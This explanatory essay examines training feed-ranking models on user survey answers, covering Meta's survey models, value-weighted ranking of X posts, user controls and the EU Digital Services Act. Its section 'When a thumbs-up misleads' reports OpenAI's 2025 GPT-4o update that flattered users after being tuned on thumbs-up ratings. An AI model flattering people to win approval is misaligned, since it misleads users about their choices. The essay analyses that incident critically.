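Outside researchers can rearrange a feed only after the platform has ranked it, but a company can also train its own models on what users say they want. An answer to "Was this video worth your time?" can serve as a label just as a click can, and YouTube uses its star ratings this way. The main difficulty is that very few people answer.

### From one answer to everyone's feed

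*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes how a team at Meta built a signal from survey answers for a large video feed. The team asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The question appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped. Asking only about videos that people finished would reveal little about the ones that put them off.

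People who answer a survey question are not a random sample of those who see it. Suppose a service asks 500 frequent users and 500 occasional users a yes-or-no question. Fifty frequent users reply, and 40 of them say yes. Ten occasional users reply, and four say yes. The raw share of yes answers is 44/60, or 73 per cent. Dividing each answer by its group's response rate makes a frequent user's answer count as 10 and an occasional user's as 50. The corrected share is 600/1,000, or 60 per cent.

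This is the inverse-propensity weighting that engineers use for clicks, but it uses the chance that someone replies to the survey instead of the chance that they look at an item. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated the chance of a reply from people's age group, region, activity and time on the platform. The same method can correct for some people seeing the question more often than others. If the question follows one video in 10,000, someone who watches 100 videos a day will see it ten times as often as someone who watches ten.

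The weighting cannot help if, among equally active people of the same age, the contented ones are more likely to reply. It also makes estimates noisier. The 60 weighted answers in the example contain about as much information as 33 answers of equal weight.

The service then needs a model to predict the answer for everyone else. Bakhshi and colleagues labelled favourable answers 1 and unfavourable ones 0, and left out neutral answers because they made the model less accurate. They used logistic regression, as Google did for its advertisements. The inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the user will do with the video. Suppose the fitted formula is

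s = −0.5 + 2 × P(finish) + 4 × P(like) − 8 × P(hide)

For video A, a clip with a misleading title, the main model predicts a 0.90 chance that the user will finish it, a 0.02 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance that the user will hide it. This gives s = 0.98, which the sigmoid turns into a 0.73 chance of a favourable answer. For video B, a baking lesson, the predictions are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.01, which give s = 1.42 and a 0.81 chance of a favourable answer.

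The last step adjusts the ranking score. If the predicted chance p is above 0.76, the system adds a fixed bonus α. If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β(0.38 − p). Otherwise, it leaves the ranking score unchanged. Suppose A has a ranking score of 0.60 and B has 0.57. With α = 0.05, B rises to 0.62 and ranks above A.

Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that about 80 per cent of the videos above it would get a favourable answer. For the lower threshold they aimed for only 60 per cent unfavourable answers, so roughly four in ten of the demoted videos could be videos users would have rated favourably. The penalty is very small just below this threshold, which limits the harm from mistakes there.

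### Learning from very few answers

Bakhshi and colleagues collected 63,708 answers to their question in 18 countries over two months. Meta (2022) says that likes and other interactions give Facebook billions of examples. YouTube's retrieval model trains on roughly 250 million examples every day, and a service that collected 5,000 survey answers a day would need 137 years to reach that number. Milli and colleagues call the scarcity of such answers a technical obstacle to feeds like the stated-preference one they simulated.

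Most users have never answered a survey, so a service can't learn each user's tastes from their answers. The survey model instead learns a general rule about what a predicted like or hide implies, and applies it to everyone. In the example, the surveys determine only the four numbers in the formula, and everything personal comes from the engagement predictions. If the main model makes the same predictions for two videos, the formula predicts the same survey answer for both, even if the user would be glad of one and regret the other. Real survey models have more inputs, such as the topic, but they still can't distinguish between videos that differ only in ways those inputs miss.

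*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop of 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute. One platform said its survey predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. Such predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation in the answers.

A weak prediction can still be useful when there are many candidates. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the video with the highest predicted answer out of 100 will, on average, have an actual answer about 0.5 standard deviations better than a random video's. Choosing by the actual answers would give a gain of 2.5 standard deviations. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some users or subjects than for others, a difference that averages can hide.

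### What companies say they have learned

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used models that predict survey answers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* finds that the use of surveys in recommendation is "far from pervasive" and that companies often run them to gauge general sentiment without using the answers in ranking. Both accounts may be right, because the workshop included some of the largest platforms, which are best able to collect enough answers.

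Companies have learned that the wording of survey questions affects the answers. Workshop participants had trouble getting answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" proved too easy a standard to meet. YouTube once used a scale with one negative option and four positive ones, the highest being "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

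Ranking by predicted survey answers can change what people see, but changing how they feel about the whole service is much harder. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. When Facebook switched to ranking for "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months.

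Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention, meaning long-term use of the service. Others did not, and the result depended on the survey question and on how the company defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. The companies described their results only in a private meeting, so readers can't check them or find out how many models failed for each one that worked. A correlation could also arise because keen users both answer more favourably and return more often.

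The Meta team's experiment is better evidence because it assigned users at random. Over 14 days, its survey model raised sessions per user by 0.030 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026. That is about three extra sessions for every 10,000, and the true effect could be close to zero. Reports of content fell by 1.36 per cent, and presses of "Not interested" fell by 2.6 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues say the test does not establish any longer-run value to users.

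### Facebook's survey model for Reels

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen users how well a video matches their interests and collects thousands of answers a day. A small model predicts the answers, using the main model's predictions as inputs. Its output affects which videos are chosen as candidates and how they are ranked in the final stage.

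Meta compared the new model with an older rule for guessing people's interests:

| | Meaning | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all videos it classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | Share of its predicted matches that were real matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Social Media Today reported that alignment with users' interests had risen from 48.3 per cent to more than 70 per cent. This appears to compare the older rule's precision with the new model's accuracy. The new model's precision was 63.2 per cent. All these figures measure how well the rule or model identifies videos that match a user's interests, not how much of the user's feed matches them.

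If Meta calculated all the figures in the table from the same answers, about 39 per cent of the videos must have been real matches. Always predicting "no match" would then have been right 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the older rule, so the older rule was easy to beat on accuracy. Out of 1,000 videos with about 393 real matches, the older rule would have found 178 matches and the new model 260, but the new model would also have picked out 151 videos that were not matches.

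By Meta's own figures, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent in live tests with more than 10 million users. Meta also reports a 5.2 per cent rise in total engagement and better retention, but does not give a figure for retention, margins of error or the length of the tests. The gain in engagement is far larger than any in the experiment by Bakhshi and colleagues, where the like rate rose by 0.169 per cent. It is hard to say why, because Meta does not define total engagement.

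### Letting users choose the values

Both Meta systems use a question written by the company. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), users decide what the feed should favour. The design uses the same 19 values as Epstein and colleagues' audit of X. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly a post supports each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is the sum of each weight times the corresponding rating.

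Suppose a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about someone baking bread for a sick neighbour has 6 for caring and 0 for wealth, so its score is 6. A baker's post about earning a first million has 1 for caring and 6 for wealth, so its score is 1 − 3 = −2. A post that gives the oven temperature for sourdough expresses none of the values and scores 0.

The post about oven temperature therefore ranks below any post that expresses even slight caring and doesn't mention wealth. In the study, the new feeds contained stronger expressions of values overall than the old ones, including values that the users had not asked for. A rating of 0 covers both posts that don't mention a value and posts that oppose it, so raising the weight on caring will not push a cruel post below a neutral one.

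Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked the language model on 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated. On average, the model's rating was 0.95 points from the mean human rating, while a single person's rating was 1.07 points from the mean of the others. The model was about as reliable as a single human rater, but an error of nearly a point is substantial on a seven-level scale.

The researchers then tested whether users could recognise the re-ranked feeds. In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value that mattered to them. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They recognised it in 89.7 per cent of trials when the value was caring, but in only 47.1 per cent when it was avoiding upsetting other people.

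In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 63.4 per cent of the time overall, 72.6 per cent if they changed one slider and 61.5 per cent if they changed more than one. The effect of their choices was therefore harder to see when they changed more sliders, although recognition did not fall much further after the second.

Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the average rank correlation between their own feed and X's feed was 0.06, which means the two feeds put a random pair of posts in the same order about 53 per cent of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But any two unrelated ways of sorting posts would give a correlation near zero, and sorting by post length might do the same. The result therefore does not show that X's feed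 works against users' values.

Both versions also drew on about 210 posts that X had selected for that person, so the experiment did not test what a feed built entirely on values would contain. Participants had to say which feed followed their settings, but not which one they would rather read, and nobody used the new feed over a period of weeks.

### Buttons and settings

Sliders help only the people who use them, and the workshop participants said that at most a few per cent of people on most platforms use any ranking control other than following accounts. Defaults matter far more. According to a 2021 Meta document, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 per cent left them hidden when hiding was the default. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find.

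The few people who use controls give companies information that likes don't contain. Meta found through its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons that some Facebook users like a post and then say they want to see less of that kind of thing. In 2022, Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback such as closing a post with the X in its corner. Ranking with this model raised a "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3 per cent and reduced inflammatory viral content by 8 to 10 per cent. Some users abuse controls, for instance by reporting posts to harm an opponent, so platforms limit how much these signals count.

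Two audits of YouTube reached very different conclusions about whether a button works for the person who presses it. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* tested the "Not interested" button with automated accounts, each of which first watched many videos on one topic. Pressing the button then removed, on average, 88 per cent of recommendations on that topic from the home page, but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video.

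*Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla, 2022) used a browser extension to study more than 20,000 YouTube users. It compared people whose rejections of videos were sent to YouTube with a control group whose rejections were not. "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent.

The automated accounts had watched almost nothing but videos on the unwanted topic and pressed the button repeatedly. A real user may reject one football video but still watch others, which gives the model conflicting evidence. The audits also used different definitions of an unwanted recommendation. The first counted any video on the topic, while the second counted videos similar to a rejected one. The button can strongly affect the home page, but pressing it once will probably change little.

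Some services let users choose whole feeds instead of giving them single buttons. On the social network Bluesky, people can build feeds with tools such as Graze and SkyFeed, and other users can subscribe to those feeds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute sees signs that at least some users want this much control. Feed builders can use rules that a large platform would never launch for everyone, but most users still have to know that another feed exists and decide to try it.

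### The EU's Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the page where the ranking appears.

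Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommendation system. Profiling means using personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. TikTok, for example, introduced a feed of videos that are popular locally and around the world. The only stated preference such a feed satisfies is the wish to avoid profiling, and it can still favour whatever gets the most views.

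The two articles do not require a company to train on surveys or rank by users' values, and they allow a profiled feed as the default. Research on Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who opted out of its algorithmic feed at 1 to 10 per cent, so a right to switch may change little for most people.

Regulators and courts have both taken enforcement action. In June 2025, the European Commission made commitments by the shopping site AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommendations. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had been switching users back to the profiled feed after they chose another one, and the court ordered Meta to make the choice last for users in the Netherlands.

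The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for its blue check marks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it extended an existing investigation of X to cover the risks of the platform's recommendation systems. Those risks fall under other articles of the act.

### When a thumbs-up misleads

More explicit feedback would not necessarily solve the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believed the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

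The tests before launch did not prevent this. Results on stored examples looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a plan to open a bakery. One answer praises the plan, and another points out that the rent is too high. The user may well give the first answer a thumbs-up, long before learning whether the bakery can cover its rent. The rating honestly reflects how the user feels at that moment, so training on it rewards the model for producing that feeling, whether or not the advice is good.

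Survey questions in a video feed have the same weakness. Users who answer seconds after a video can't take account of how tired they will be the next morning. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes a better-timed question on the dating app Hinge, which asks people about their dates after they have met. This would be harder to do for short videos, because people remember a date as a definite event, but few could say a week later which of 300 videos had been worth watching.

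### Which signals survive a launch decision

Survey answers are another proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to them as it does to clicks. Companies also choose which surveys to use. *Ranking by Engagement* argues that platforms value engagement mainly as a means to retention, and they can be expected to judge surveys by their effect on retention too.

Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether three survey questions improved a forecast of who would return the next day. The forecast had an AUC of 0.830 without survey answers and 0.860 with answers to a question about returning to the platform. A question about matching interests gave 0.838 and "worth your time" gave 0.828, neither a significant improvement. A company that selected questions by this test would keep the one about returning and drop "worth your time", which comes closest to asking whether users were glad they had watched.

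Ranking a feed by "worth your time" answers could still improve retention, even if a single answer does little to predict whether that person returns. Meta reports better retention from ranking Reels by interest, although answers about interest barely improved predictions of whether people would return.

The question about returning also has a more basic limit. It may help the service predict what people will do, but it doesn't measure whether they want to do it. If asked how likely they are to come back for more videos like this one, the twenty people who open a video app every night and keep meaning to go to bed earlier can truthfully say "very likely". The survey model will then give such videos a bonus.

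Companies can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. This match may have been a good reason to demote the posts, but if the claim is true, the company had decided what it wanted to demote before it asked.

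Companies also often tie employees' performance targets to engagement, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. An engineer whose bonus depends on this quarter's visits has little reason to propose a signal that might not show benefits until next year.

A company could instead use survey answers in the launch metric itself, but it would have to choose how to count them. In the bedtime reminder example, the twenty people's visits fell from 30 nights a month to the 10 they wanted, while the other eighty continued to visit every night. The hundred users' total therefore fell from 3,000 visits a month to 2,600, but the number of visits they were glad of stayed at 2,600. A metric like YouTube's "valued watchtime", which adds up the time people were glad to spend, would show no gain, so the company might still drop the reminder. The share of visits that people were glad of would rise from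 87 to 100 per cent, but a service could also raise that share by driving away users who are hard to please.
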